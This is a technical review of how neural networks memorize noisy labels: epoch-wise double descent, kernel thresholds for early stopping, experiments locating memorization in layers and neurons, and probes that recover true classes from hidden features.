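Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same remedy on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. In the five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. A smaller learning rate for the last layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In ResNet-18, the later layers learned faster, and a smaller learning rate for the later half also removed the double descent.

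### A noise threshold and two more ways to remove the effect

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, also start from a linear model with fast and slow directions, and put the noise only in the fast ones. Test error rises midway through training because the model fits the noisy directions first, then falls as the model learns the slow directions, which are informative and clean. In their model, the noise level and the ratio of features to examples determine whether double descent occurs and whether test error is lowest at the end of training or earlier.

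They tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at four widths and noise rates from 0 to 10%, ten runs each, this time with SGD. Without noise, test error fell steadily at every width. Below 2.5% noise there was no double descent, and the two narrowest networks showed little or none at any noise rate. The two widest networks behaved as follows:

| Noise rate | Test error in the standard and the widest ResNet-18 |
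|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | No double descent |
| 2.5 to 5% | Double descent, lowest at the end of training |
| 10% | Strong double descent, lowest at the early minimum |

The result at 10% label noise conflicts with a case that Nakkiran and colleagues report at the same noise rate, where the final error was lower than the early minimum. They trained with Adam, so the noise rate at which the early minimum becomes lower than the final error probably depends on the training recipe.

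One of the two ways Stephenson and Lee removed double descent was to delete the fine detail from the training images. They kept only the 100 directions along which the images vary most, which account for 90% of the variation. The double descent disappeared and the network still fitted its training labels, but test error got worse because the deleted detail was useful. This supports the idea that informative features that are learned slowly cause the later fall in test error.

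In the other experiment, they trained the network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced the last layer's weights with the values that layer would reach after unlimited training, which they could calculate directly. Test error no longer rose and fell at any noise rate from 0 to 40%, and with noisy labels it was lower than under standard training.

These results are evidence that effective model complexity doesn't fully explain epoch-wise double descent. The hypothesis suggests that double descent occurs at every noise rate, but in the experiments it occurs only above a threshold. The hypothesis also predicts double descent for any training procedure that becomes able to fit more examples than the training set contains, but the effect doesn't occur when training uses the recalculated last layer.

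It is less clear which part of a network learns more slowly. Heckel and Yilmaz removed double descent by slowing the last layer's training, whereas Stephenson and Lee removed it by moving the last layer straight to its end point. If double descent arose only because the last layer learns faster than the others, moving it further ahead should not have helped. Together, the experiments show that the relative timing of the layers matters, but not which timing is harmful.

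### One run over 100,000 epochs

Unlike these studies, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) shows separate curves for clean and mislabeled examples. Kubo, Uda and Iida trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, using Adam with a very small learning rate of 0.00001. The table shows results during training for their largest network, which has six hidden layers.

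| Epochs | Clean examples | Wrong labels | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Network learns them | Hardly any fitted | Falls |
| 100–7,000 | Network goes on fitting them | $M$ rises | Rises |
| 7,000–100,000 | Fitted | Fitted, and they stay fitted | Falls again |

Test loss starts to rise at epoch 100, when the network starts to fit wrong labels. The loss on the wrong labels falls most steeply from about epoch 1,000, in the middle of that rise. Test loss starts to fall again at epoch 7,000, when the network has fitted the wrong labels well. From then on $M$ is high and the true-class fraction $R$ must be low, so the later improvement on new images is not a return to the true-class phase. In modular addition, however, weight decay can make a network stop giving wrong answers it had memorized.

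These turning points are in the test loss. The loss also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers, so it can change direction at a different epoch than the error rate.

Kubo and colleagues trained two smaller networks for a million epochs each. The weights per image in the table follow from the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Weights per training image | Test loss after the early minimum |
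|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.4 | 288 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 | 9.2 | 184 | Stays about level |
| 2 | 3.7 | 74 | Rises |

All three networks fitted clean and mislabeled examples about equally well by the end, so fitting every label is not enough to cause the later fall in test error, even after a million epochs. This is a problem for the capacity explanation, because all three networks could eventually fit the whole training set. The explanation could still hold if the smaller networks remained too close to the threshold.

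### How error can fall while every wrong label stays fitted

The memorized fraction is measured only on the mislabeled training images, while test error is measured only on new images. Test error can therefore fall while the network still fits every wrong label it has memorized, provided that those labels affect its predictions only on images very close to the mislabeled ones.

In the linear example, the damage from the fast feature stayed at 2.00 while the model kept learning the slow feature. Similarly, the harm from memorized labels in a classifier can stop growing once the network has memorized them all, and what the network still learns about the classes can then lower the error.

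The harm may also be small to begin with. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyze this with kernel methods, which predict the label of a new input by measuring its similarity to every training example. When inputs have many dimensions, this similarity has two parts. A shared part, of strength $\mu_1^2$, links any two inputs that overlap. An individual part, of strength $\mu_\star^2$, counts only when an input is compared with itself, so it adds nothing when a new input is compared with the training examples.

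Suppose the shared rule gives a training example a score of $+1$, but its given label is $-1$. Ignoring all other examples, the model has to shift the score by $-2$. A new input whose overlap with this example is 0.05 then shifts by

$$-2 \times 0.05 \times \frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_1^2+\mu_\star^2}.$$

If the two parts are equally strong, this is $-0.05$. If $\mu_1$ is three times $\mu_\star$, it is $-0.09$, and if $\mu_1$ is 0.3 times $\mu_\star$, it is only $-0.008$. One such shift is harmless, but those from thousands of wrong labels can add up. A stronger individual part makes each shift smaller, but it also lets the model fit the correct labels one by one, so it learns less about the rule from them.

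In the six-layer network of Kubo and colleagues, the internal signals of mislabeled images moved away from those of clean images of the same class, and the signals of new images that the network classified correctly followed those of the clean images. This resembles the individual part of the kernel. But the network with four hidden layers showed about the same separation without a later fall in test error, so separation alone does not produce that fall.

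### A phase diagram for the need to stop early

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová asked for which kernels the lowest test error comes before interpolation. In their data there are two classes, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follows a common linear rule, and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ is random, so about half of it is wrong. They solved the learning curves exactly in the limit of many examples and many dimensions, for training without regularization. The answer depends only on whether the ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ exceeds

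$$c(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

| Share of random labels | Share of wrong labels | Threshold for $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.34 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.16 |

If the ratio is above the threshold, the shared part is too strong, and test error reaches a minimum at a finite time and later rises. If the ratio is at or below the threshold, test error falls until interpolation, so stopping early can only increase it. More random labels lower the threshold, so more kernels need early stopping.

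Far below the threshold, the individual part dominates. The test error keeps falling throughout training, so early stopping doesn't help, but the final error is higher than at the threshold. In this setting, the lowest error over every kernel in the family and every stopping time occurs exactly at the threshold and at the end of training, when the model has fitted every wrong label.

The number of examples and the size of the starting weights do not move the threshold, but they change how much training too long hurts performance. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, the threshold is 26% random labels. Above it, early stopping helps, but the contour lines in the phase diagram mark losses of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points from training too long.

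In the theory, the need to stop early is also separate from the order in which the model learns the rule and memorizes the random labels. In simulations with the full kernel, test error sometimes reached its minimum after the model had memorized nearly all the random labels, and sometimes while many were still unfitted. With large starting weights, the rule took longer to show in the predictions, so the model memorized the random labels first.

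### Deep networks at their best after memorization

The theory came out of an experiment in which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained real networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images. The training set also included 1,400 images of automobiles, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". They measured test error on 2,000 new cat and dog images. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 weights per training image. They trained for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, with a squared-error loss and no augmentation or weight decay, and the curves average 28 to 30 runs.

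In a two-layer convolutional network, and in one whose convolutional weights stayed at their random starting values, test error fell and later rose as the network fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks, including residual networks, reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and their test error hardly rose afterwards.

Automobiles are an easy case, though, because no test image shows one, so what the network memorizes about them need not affect how it classifies cats and dogs. A control experiment instead put the random labels on 1,400 other images of cats and dogs, which makes about 10% of all labels wrong. With about 10 or 100 weights per image, the deeper networks again had their lowest average error after fitting all the random labels. The error of some deeper networks still rose visibly later, but less than the shallow network's.

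The result also held under a more common training setup with cross-entropy loss, random crops and flips, and a decreasing learning rate. Five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each fitted all the random labels while their test error stayed near its minimum, whether the randomly labeled images were automobiles or cats and dogs. For one residual network, this was true even when 80% of the training images were automobiles with random labels. The minimum itself varied greatly between conditions, so random labels still did harm when they replaced correct ones.

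Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep image classifiers do not benefit from early stopping even under heavy label noise. Their evidence is narrower than this, because only about one label in ten was wrong in the cats-and-dogs control, and the runs with more label noise used images of automobiles.

In the mixup experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the test accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet fell during training from a peak of 81% to 55% when half of the labels had been redrawn at random. Network size alone does not explain why test accuracy falls in some experiments and not in others. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, more than 200 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its test error still rose midway through training in the double-descent experiments with 10% label noise.

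The ResNet in the mixup experiments trained for only 200 epochs, so its accuracy might have recovered later. The number of classes and the much higher share of wrong labels among images like those in the test set may also matter. Training the same deep networks for 1,500 epochs on all ten classes, at 10 to 50% uniform noise, would distinguish between these explanations.

### When to expect an early peak

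Test accuracy peaks early only if the network fits wrong labels during the run. Networks that are too small or strongly regularized may never fit them, and their test error can fall steadily. An early peak also requires enough wrong labels. In ResNet-18 the minimum was about 2.5%, although the rise in test error can be hard to see near that level because test error also fluctuates from epoch to epoch.

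The peak also depends on which images are mislabeled. It should be largest when the wrong labels are spread over the same kinds of images that appear in the test set, as under uniform noise, and weak or absent when the mislabeled images resemble nothing in the test set, like the automobiles. This fits the milder effect of image-search errors at high noise rates.

Test accuracy also drops if the network fits wrong labels through features that it uses for new images, as shallow networks and kernels with a strong shared part do, but it can hold steady if the network fits them almost individually. The kernel theory gives an exact threshold between these cases. Nobody has an equivalent for networks that learn their own features, so one currently has to train a deep network to see which case applies. In some tasks, such as modular addition, test accuracy becomes high only late in training, so there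 is no early general rule that memorization could damage.

Short runs can't show whether a drop in test accuracy is permanent. The MNIST runs with SGD had fitted all their wrong labels by about epoch 120 and ended at epoch 200 with low test accuracy. The six-layer network on CIFAR-10 was trained at a far smaller learning rate, and its test loss began falling again only after 7,000 epochs. The MNIST networks might have recovered with more training, or they may be like the network with two hidden layers, whose test loss did not recover in a million epochs.

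## Which layers and neurons fit the wrong labels

Fitting wrong labels does less harm to a network's accuracy on new images if the network does it with parts that it hardly uses for anything else. If those parts were a few layers or neurons, an engineer could remove them after training. Studies disagree about where the fitting happens. Some found it in the last few layers, others in a handful of neurons scattered through the network or in gradual changes across most layers.

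### Three tests

Locating memorization means finding the parts of a network that make it predict the wrong given labels and that it could lose without forgetting much else. Researchers use three kinds of test:

- They measure the features at each layer and check whether images with the same given label have moved closer together. The network itself stays unchanged.
- They reset one layer's weights, for example to their values from an earlier epoch (called rewinding), and check which predictions survive.
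- They switch off single neurons until the prediction for one image changes.

The first test finds where in the network a wrong label becomes visible, the second finds which layers the network needs to produce it, and the third measures how much the network must be damaged to change it. The tests can identify different parts of the network.

### Class geometry in each layer

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used the first test in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They redrew half of the labels in CIFAR-100 at random, then trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, until it fitted nearly all the labels.

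At each layer, the images of one class form a cloud of points. Stephenson and colleagues measured how easily a flat boundary can separate these clouds. A layer's capacity is $P/N$, where $N$ is its number of units and $P$ is the largest number of classes for which a boundary can separate most random divisions of the classes into two groups. A boundary can separate about $2N$ unrelated points. If the 50 images in each class have nothing in common, they count as 50 separate points, so the lowest possible capacity is $2/50 = 0.04$.

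They calculated the capacity twice for the relabeled images, grouping them by true class and by given label.

| Images | Grouped by | Capacity at the test accuracy peak | Capacity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | True class | Rises with depth | Rises with depth |
| Relabeled | True class | Rises with depth | Lower than at the peak in the last layers |
| Relabeled | Given label | Near 0.04 in every layer | Near 0.04 in early layers, much higher in the last ones |

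The early layers still grouped relabeled images by their true class after the network had memorized the wrong labels. AlexNet and ResNet-18 gave similar results. But in a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on artificial clusters of points, the grouping by given label began after the second layer.

Once the network fits the images, its last layer has to group them by given label, because the class scores are weighted sums of that layer's features. The informative finding is therefore how late the grouping begins. But capacity depends on what images with the same given label have in common, so it would hardly change if an early layer singled out one cat labeled "dog" without moving it closer to the other images with that label. Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues found to be high for mislabeled images, has the same limitation.

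Stephenson and colleagues therefore also rewound single layers of the fully trained network. Rewinding the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to an earlier epoch brought test accuracy above 90% of the best value reached with early stopping. In ResNet-18, the last two layers had this effect, and the last one worked best when reset to its untrained starting weights. These results show that the late layers are responsible for much of the damage to test accuracy. Whether the rewound networks still fit the wrong labels is unclear, because Stephenson and colleagues scored them on test images and on the whole training set, without a separate curve for $M$.

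### Rewinding scored on the wrong labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) provided that curve. They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers), usually with 10% of the labels wrong.

When a tenth of the training examples were mislabeled, they contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths together, and no layer stood out. The gradients of the clean and mislabeled examples also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which ResNet-9 memorized the wrong labels.

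This is weak evidence about where the network stores the labels. When training has nearly converged, the total gradient in each layer is close to zero, so its two parts must be about equal in size and opposite in direction no matter where the network stores them. As expected, the total gradient was much smaller than either part.

The rewinding results are stronger. $M$ stayed below 20% until epoch 30, yet after any single layer, even one of the final layers, was rewound to before that epoch, the network still predicted most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most were often the same for clean and mislabeled examples, and they varied with the task. In ResNet-50, the third block mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.

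They then reset one layer to its starting weights, froze all the others and retrained the reset layer on clean examples only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels. This can happen if earlier layers already give a cat image mislabeled as a dog the features of a dog. A new last layer that learns to recognize dogs from correct examples will then classify that image as a dog too.

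### Removing neurons one at a time

For the third test, Maini and colleagues used a trained ResNet-9 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the channel (the output of one convolutional filter) whose removal would raise the loss on that image most while affecting other images little. They set this channel to zero and repeated both steps until the network's prediction for the image changed.

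On average, a mislabeled image needed 5.1 channel removals and a clean one needed 15.7. For more than 90% of the memorized images, fewer than 10 were enough. The number of removals separated mislabeled from clean images with an AUROC of 0.89. The removed channels were spread over many layers, and the spread was similar for clean and mislabeled images. Removing the channels for a mislabeled image hurt performance on the rest of the training set less than removing those for a clean image.

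Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons in various layers are responsible for memorization. Another possible explanation is that memorized predictions are easier to overturn. A cat mislabeled "dog" shares features with other cats that count against the wrong label, whereas a correctly labeled cat's features support its label. The network may therefore predict the wrong label by a smaller margin, and removing a few neurons could reverse the prediction even if hundreds contribute to it. Comparing clean and mislabeled images with equal margins would help distinguish these explanations.

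They also showed that training can force memorization into chosen neurons. In their "example-tied dropout", some neurons in each layer are always active, and each training example has a few neurons of its own that are active only when that example is in the batch. After training, they switched off all the example-specific neurons. The table shows accuracies in percent for ResNet-9, with 10% of the labels wrong.

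| Dataset | Clean examples, before | After | Wrong labels fitted, before | After | Test accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 1.4 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

Most of the clean examples that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset. The method sets in advance where the network fits the wrong labels, so it does not show where ordinary training fits them. With ordinary dropout, the network still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels.

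### From "resetting removes it" to "it is stored here"

Rewinding experiments invite an inference that runs as follows:

1. Resetting a layer makes the network stop predicting the wrong labels.
2. The reset leaves the predictions for clean examples nearly unchanged.
3. The network therefore needs this layer to produce the wrong labels.
4. The wrong labels are therefore stored in this layer.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth does not, because the layer may only pass on information from elsewhere. If layer 2 responds distinctively to one particular cat image and layer 5 turns that response into the label "dog", resetting either layer removes the wrong label, even though neither layer stores it alone.

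The size of the margin can also mislead. Suppose the features a mislabeled cat shares with other cats favor "cat" by 3 points, and each of six layers adds the same amount in favor of "dog".

| Added by each layer | Lead of "dog" | Lead after resetting one layer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | No layer stores the label |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.25 | Every layer stores the label |

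All six layers contribute equally to fitting the label whether its lead is large or small, but resetting a single layer changes the network's prediction only when the lead is small. A reset that leaves the prediction unchanged therefore does not show that the layer is uninvolved.

Retraining a layer on clean examples supports a firmer conclusion only if the wrong labels come back, because the other layers must then contain enough information to produce them. If the wrong labels do not come back, the layer may have held them, or retraining may have found a different solution for the clean examples. In one MNIST run, $M$ rose above 70% while a layer was retraining and then ended below 10%.

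### Why the two image studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues measured whether resetting a late layer restores test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues measured whether it makes the network forget the wrong labels. Resetting a late layer can restore test accuracy without removing the wrong labels if the earlier layers have learned to single out each mislabeled image but still treat new images normally. Neither study reports both test accuracy and $M$ for the rewound networks, so we don't know how much of the disagreement this explains.

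The networks also had different amounts to memorize. Redrawing half of the labels over 100 classes leaves about 4.3 bits of uncertainty per image about the label once the true class is known, compared with 0.8 bits for 10% wrong labels over ten classes. Stephenson and colleagues also trained with Adam at a small learning rate for up to 1,000 epochs, while Maini and colleagues used SGD at a much larger learning rate for 50 epochs.

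Architecture probably matters less than these differences. Stephenson and colleagues found the late-layer pattern in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and Maini and colleagues found dispersed memorization in two ResNets and a transformer. But the most important layers changed with the architecture.

The results also depend on the kind of example. When Maini and colleagues repeated their tests on unusual images with correct labels, they could retrain any single layer on typical images alone and the network still classified the unusual ones correctly. One reason may be that training on typical images helps a network classify unusual ones but doesn't help it fit random wrong labels. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studied small groups of examples that break a pattern common in the rest of the data, and found that the neurons most important for memorizing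 them were spread over several early layers.

### Fine-tuned language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested the methods for finding which layers fit wrong labels before relying on them. They fine-tuned four pretrained language models, each with 12 layers, on classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. In a control experiment, training on a task with wrong labels could change only two layers, which they had chosen in advance. Methods that reset layers identified these two almost perfectly. Two other methods, which picked the layer with the largest gradients and the layer that most improved a classifier's ability to tell clean from mislabeled texts, were correct only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

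They then fine-tuned all layers on 12 tasks with 15% wrong labels. To test a layer, they replaced its weights with those from a copy of the model fine-tuned on the correct labels, or retrained it on clean examples. For most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer undid the model's fit to less than 15% of the wrong labels. In two tasks that they examined closely, they had to change 7 to 10 consecutive layers to undo the fit to all of them.

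Early layers mattered more than late ones overall. To see why, Dankers and Titov drew a line between the centers of two classes at each layer and tracked the position of mislabeled texts along it. The texts started near their true class and gradually moved towards the class of their wrong label. Replacing the lower six layers stopped this movement in every task, while replacing the upper six had a similar effect in only a few. If a text has already moved most of the way by layer 6, upper layers that have learned only correct labels will still put it in the wrong class.

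The layers that contributed most to memorization varied between tasks. The better a model generalized on a task, the more its later layers contributed, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.75 across all models. A model that generalizes poorly may have to treat texts individually from the first layers. These models had learned general language features before they saw any wrong labels, so the early layers may play a different role in networks trained from scratch. In a 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

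### Late neurons that depend on early computations

Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic show how both accounts can be partly right. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong, and studied the first digit of the answer. The network first gave the correct digit for nearly all mislabeled sums, then memorized the wrong digits. This is the reverse of the order in modular addition, perhaps because in ordinary addition, sums of numbers with the same leading digits usually begin with the same digit.

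Du and colleagues then copied neuron outputs from before memorization into the final network. Doing this in the higher layers removed much of the memorization and hardly affected answers to new sums, while doing it in the lower layers had less effect. One sum, 3536 + 4028, had the wrong answer 6108 instead of 7564. A neuron that normally responds strongly to 7564 had an output of 2.07 for this sum before memorization and 0.18 afterwards. Its outputs for other sums became noisier but kept their general pattern.

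The memorized answers still depended on earlier computations. Switching off the parts of the first layer that read the numbers' leading digits severely disrupted addition but had less effect on memorized answers. Switching off the parts that read the second digits had about the same effect on memorized answers but hardly affected addition. This makes sense if the network needs many of the digits to recognize a particular sum. The wrong answer appears in late neurons, but the information that triggers it comes from across the input.

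### Dividing neurons into two groups

If the neurons that memorize were different from those that generalize, removing the first group should leave a network that knows only the rule. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* tried this on its one-hidden-layer networks for modular arithmetic. It ranked the neurons by "strength", which is roughly the largest contribution that a neuron can make to any answer. For a neuron with input weights $u$ and $v$, output weights $w$ and activation function $\phi$, this is

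$$\max_k |w_k| \cdot \phi\big(\max_i |u_i| + \max_j |v_j|\big).$$

A second ranking ordered neurons by how periodic their output weights were, since the rule for modular addition relies on periodic weights. The procedure added neurons one by one, starting with the most periodic, and kept the group with the highest accuracy on correctly labeled validation questions. It also worked up from the least periodic neuron to find the smallest group that still reproduced the wrong answers.

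In sufficiently wide networks, the two groups did not overlap. But the group chosen for generalization was only somewhat more accurate on new questions than the full network, and most of the gain came at low noise rates. The two rankings performed about equally well on modular addition.

Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights worked far better than removing whole neurons. The filtered network answered nearly all new questions correctly even with 80% wrong labels in training, while the discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels. Filtering only the neurons chosen for generalization recovered much less accuracy, so many neurons outside that group must hold part of the rule. A single neuron can also both hold part of the rule and fit wrong labels. But the filter has a large advantage because it uses the known mathematical form of the solution, and nobody knows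 that form for photographs.

### Directions instead of neurons

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits each weight matrix into directions without needing to know the rule. It orders the directions by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change along a direction, averaged over many training examples. A direction used for one memorized example may have a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for 999 others, which averages 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 for every example averages 1. Directions used for memorization should therefore be among the flattest on average, even though they are sharp for individual examples.

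Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% random labels. In its last layer, clean images activated the 10% of weight directions with the highest loss curvature more than twice as strongly as images whose wrong labels the network had memorized. Ranking the directions by their size in the weight matrix showed no such pattern. This comparison does not by itself show that removing the flat, low-curvature directions would make the network forget the wrong labels. When they removed such directions from a language model, it recited far less memorized text, but it also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

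## What internal features keep of the true class

When a network has memorized the wrong label "dog" for a photograph of a cat, its hidden layers may still respond to the photograph much as they respond to photographs of other cats. In that case, training on the wrong label has changed only the last steps of the computation. Alternatively, it may have overwritten what the network had learned about the image.

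Answering this means keeping three things apart:

- The output is the class that the network predicts.
- The recoverable class is the one that a probe, a separate and simple classifier, can work out from the features in one layer.
- The class in use is the one that the network's own later layers respond to. A probe can't show this. One has to change the features or the weights and watch the predictions.

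A probe can also succeed when the network's training contributed nothing. Simple classifiers recognize most handwritten digits from the raw pixels, so high probe accuracy on MNIST doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned or retained anything.

### A probe built from the wrong labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained eight combinations of network and dataset on noisy labels, drawing replacement labels from all classes. They stopped each run when the network fitted at least 99% of the given labels, or after 500 epochs. They then built a probe for individual layers from the same noisy training set:

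1. Group the training images by given label and collect their features in the chosen layer.
2. For each label, find the main directions along which the features extend from zero, using enough of them to cover 99% of the variation.
3. For a new image, measure the angle between its features and each label's set of directions, and predict the label with the smallest angle.

They call this the minimum angle subspace classifier. It is equivalent to choosing the class $c$ with the largest value of

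$$\sum_i (x \cdot p_i^c)^2,$$

where $x$ is the list of features and $p_i^c$ are the directions for class $c$. Suppose that a layer has two features with values 2 and 0.5, that "cat" has the single direction (1, 0) and that "dog" has (0.6, 0.8). The sums are 4 for "cat" and 2.56 for "dog", so the probe predicts "cat".

It may seem odd that a probe built from wrong labels can find true classes. The simplest probe, which compares an image with the average features of each label, shows why. If the experimenter selects a share $p$ of the images and the mislabeled ones keep the features of their true class, the average for label $k$ is

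$$(1-p)\,\mu_k + p\,\bar\mu,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average for true class $k$ and $\bar\mu$ the average over all images. The second term is the same for every label. Noise therefore shrinks the differences between labels but doesn't change their direction. A network has enough weights to store individual labels, whereas a probe with a few numbers per class has to average over them. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried five standard probes, including this one, and found broadly similar accuracies.

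### Accuracy on new images

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The "given" probe uses the noisy labels and the "true" probe uses the correct ones, which Ketha and Ramaswamy supplied after training. Both columns report the layer with the highest test accuracy, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are.

| Network and dataset | Trained on correct labels | 40% noise: network | Given probe | True probe | 80% noise: network | Given probe | True probe |
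|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9 | 73.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 32.1 | 83.4 | 95.8 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 61.4 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 25.6 | 73.9 | 79.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 52.4 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 20.5 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

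At noise rates from 20 to 80%, the probe trained on the given labels was more accurate than the network in every combination except ResNet-18 at 20%, where it was 0.3 points less accurate. On MNIST at 40% noise, it recovered nearly all the accuracy the network had lost. On photographs it recovered much less, and the gap between it and the probe trained on the true labels widened with noise.

The probes mostly recover accuracy the network had earlier in training. On MNIST, the probe on the last hidden layer stayed close to the best test accuracy early stopping would have given, and on Fashion-MNIST the probe on the best layer came near it. However, probes on one layer of AlexNet on CIFAR-100 did better than early stopping at noise rates below 60%, and probes on early layers of ResNet-18 did better at high noise rates.

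The best layer depended on the network. In the fully connected network on MNIST, the later layers did well even at 80% noise. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the best layer was the one that receives the output of the last convolutional block. In ResNet-18, it was one of the earliest layers, which have 16,384 features per image, compared with 512 at the end of the network.

### Probes on untrained networks

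Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the probing on networks with random starting weights, which classify images at chance level. At noise rates above 20%, given probes on these networks' features still had higher test accuracy than the fully trained networks. Outperforming the memorizing network is therefore a weak test, because a probe can pass it with features that no label has influenced.

The untrained network is the better comparison. With true probes, at least one layer of the trained network beat the untrained network in every combination. The same was usually true with given probes, but not in some of the noisiest runs. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) compared the best layer of each network. At 80% noise, the untrained network did better for the fully connected architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for AlexNet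 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The untrained AlexNet also did better at 60% noise.

ResNet-18 is the most doubtful case. Probe accuracy in the layer just before the first residual block hardly changed during training. At high noise rates, it exceeded the network's best early-stopping accuracy even before training. The large gap between probe and network accuracy in the table therefore comes more from an early layer that preserves the image in a form the probe can use than from anything ResNet-18 learned that its predictions don't reflect.

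In the fully connected networks, probes on later layers were often more accurate than the same probe on the pixels. For example, in a version trained with Adam at 40% noise, probe accuracy was about 95% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10, both higher than on the pixels. Training thus improved these features even though more than a third of the labels were wrong.

### The mislabeled images themselves

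All of these accuracies are for new images, which never had a wrong label. They don't measure whether a network still encodes the true class of a cat it learned to call "dog". The best evidence on that comes from an experiment Ketha and Ramaswamy ran for a different purpose. They used the given probe to relabel the training set, choosing the layer with the best accuracy on held-out images, and counted how many mislabeled examples got their true class back.

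As a control, the last column of the table gives the percentage of the given labels that the same kind of probe could match at 80% noise on a network trained only on correct labels. A probe that found every true class would match 28%, the share of labels that are still correct. A much higher number means the probe itself can memorize labels, whatever the network has learned. The percentages in this column follow from the relative gains the study reports.

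| Network and dataset | True class recovered, 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% | Given labels matched on a correctly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 93.7% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 72.1% | 35% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 66.2% | 42% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 77.6% | 38.7% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 29% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 17.7% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 5.5% | 96% |
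| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | nearly 100% |

The convolutional network on MNIST provides the clearest evidence. At 40% noise it fitted 98.6% of all given labels, so $M$, the share of wrong labels it had memorized, was at least 96%. The probe still assigned 91% of the mislabeled digits to their true class, although it had used their wrong labels, so a middle or late layer still grouped most of these digits correctly.

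In the fully connected network on MNIST, the features did change. The probe can hardly memorize digit labels by itself, since it matched only 29% on the correctly trained network. But after training at 80% noise, it recovered the true class of only 8% of the mislabeled digits, so the network must have moved these digits towards their wrong labels, or at least made them easy to tell apart. The probe still classified 83% of new digits correctly, which shows that features that work well on new images may not preserve the true class of mislabeled training images.

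The CIFAR-10 rows are weak evidence either way, because the probe can fit nearly any labels there. When it returns the wrong label, the cause may be the probe rather than the network's features. The probe trained on true labels has the same problem. In the fully connected network, it recovered the true class of over 99% of the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images but classified only 48 to 54% of new images correctly, because it had memorized the correct labels it was given. A fair test would build the probe from one half of the mislabeled images and score it on the other half.

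Retraining on the probe's labels raised test accuracy where the probe had removed many label errors, as with the convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It barely helped the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, where the probe had left the labels almost unchanged. The retrained networks generally did no better on new images than the probe alone.

### How the gap develops during training

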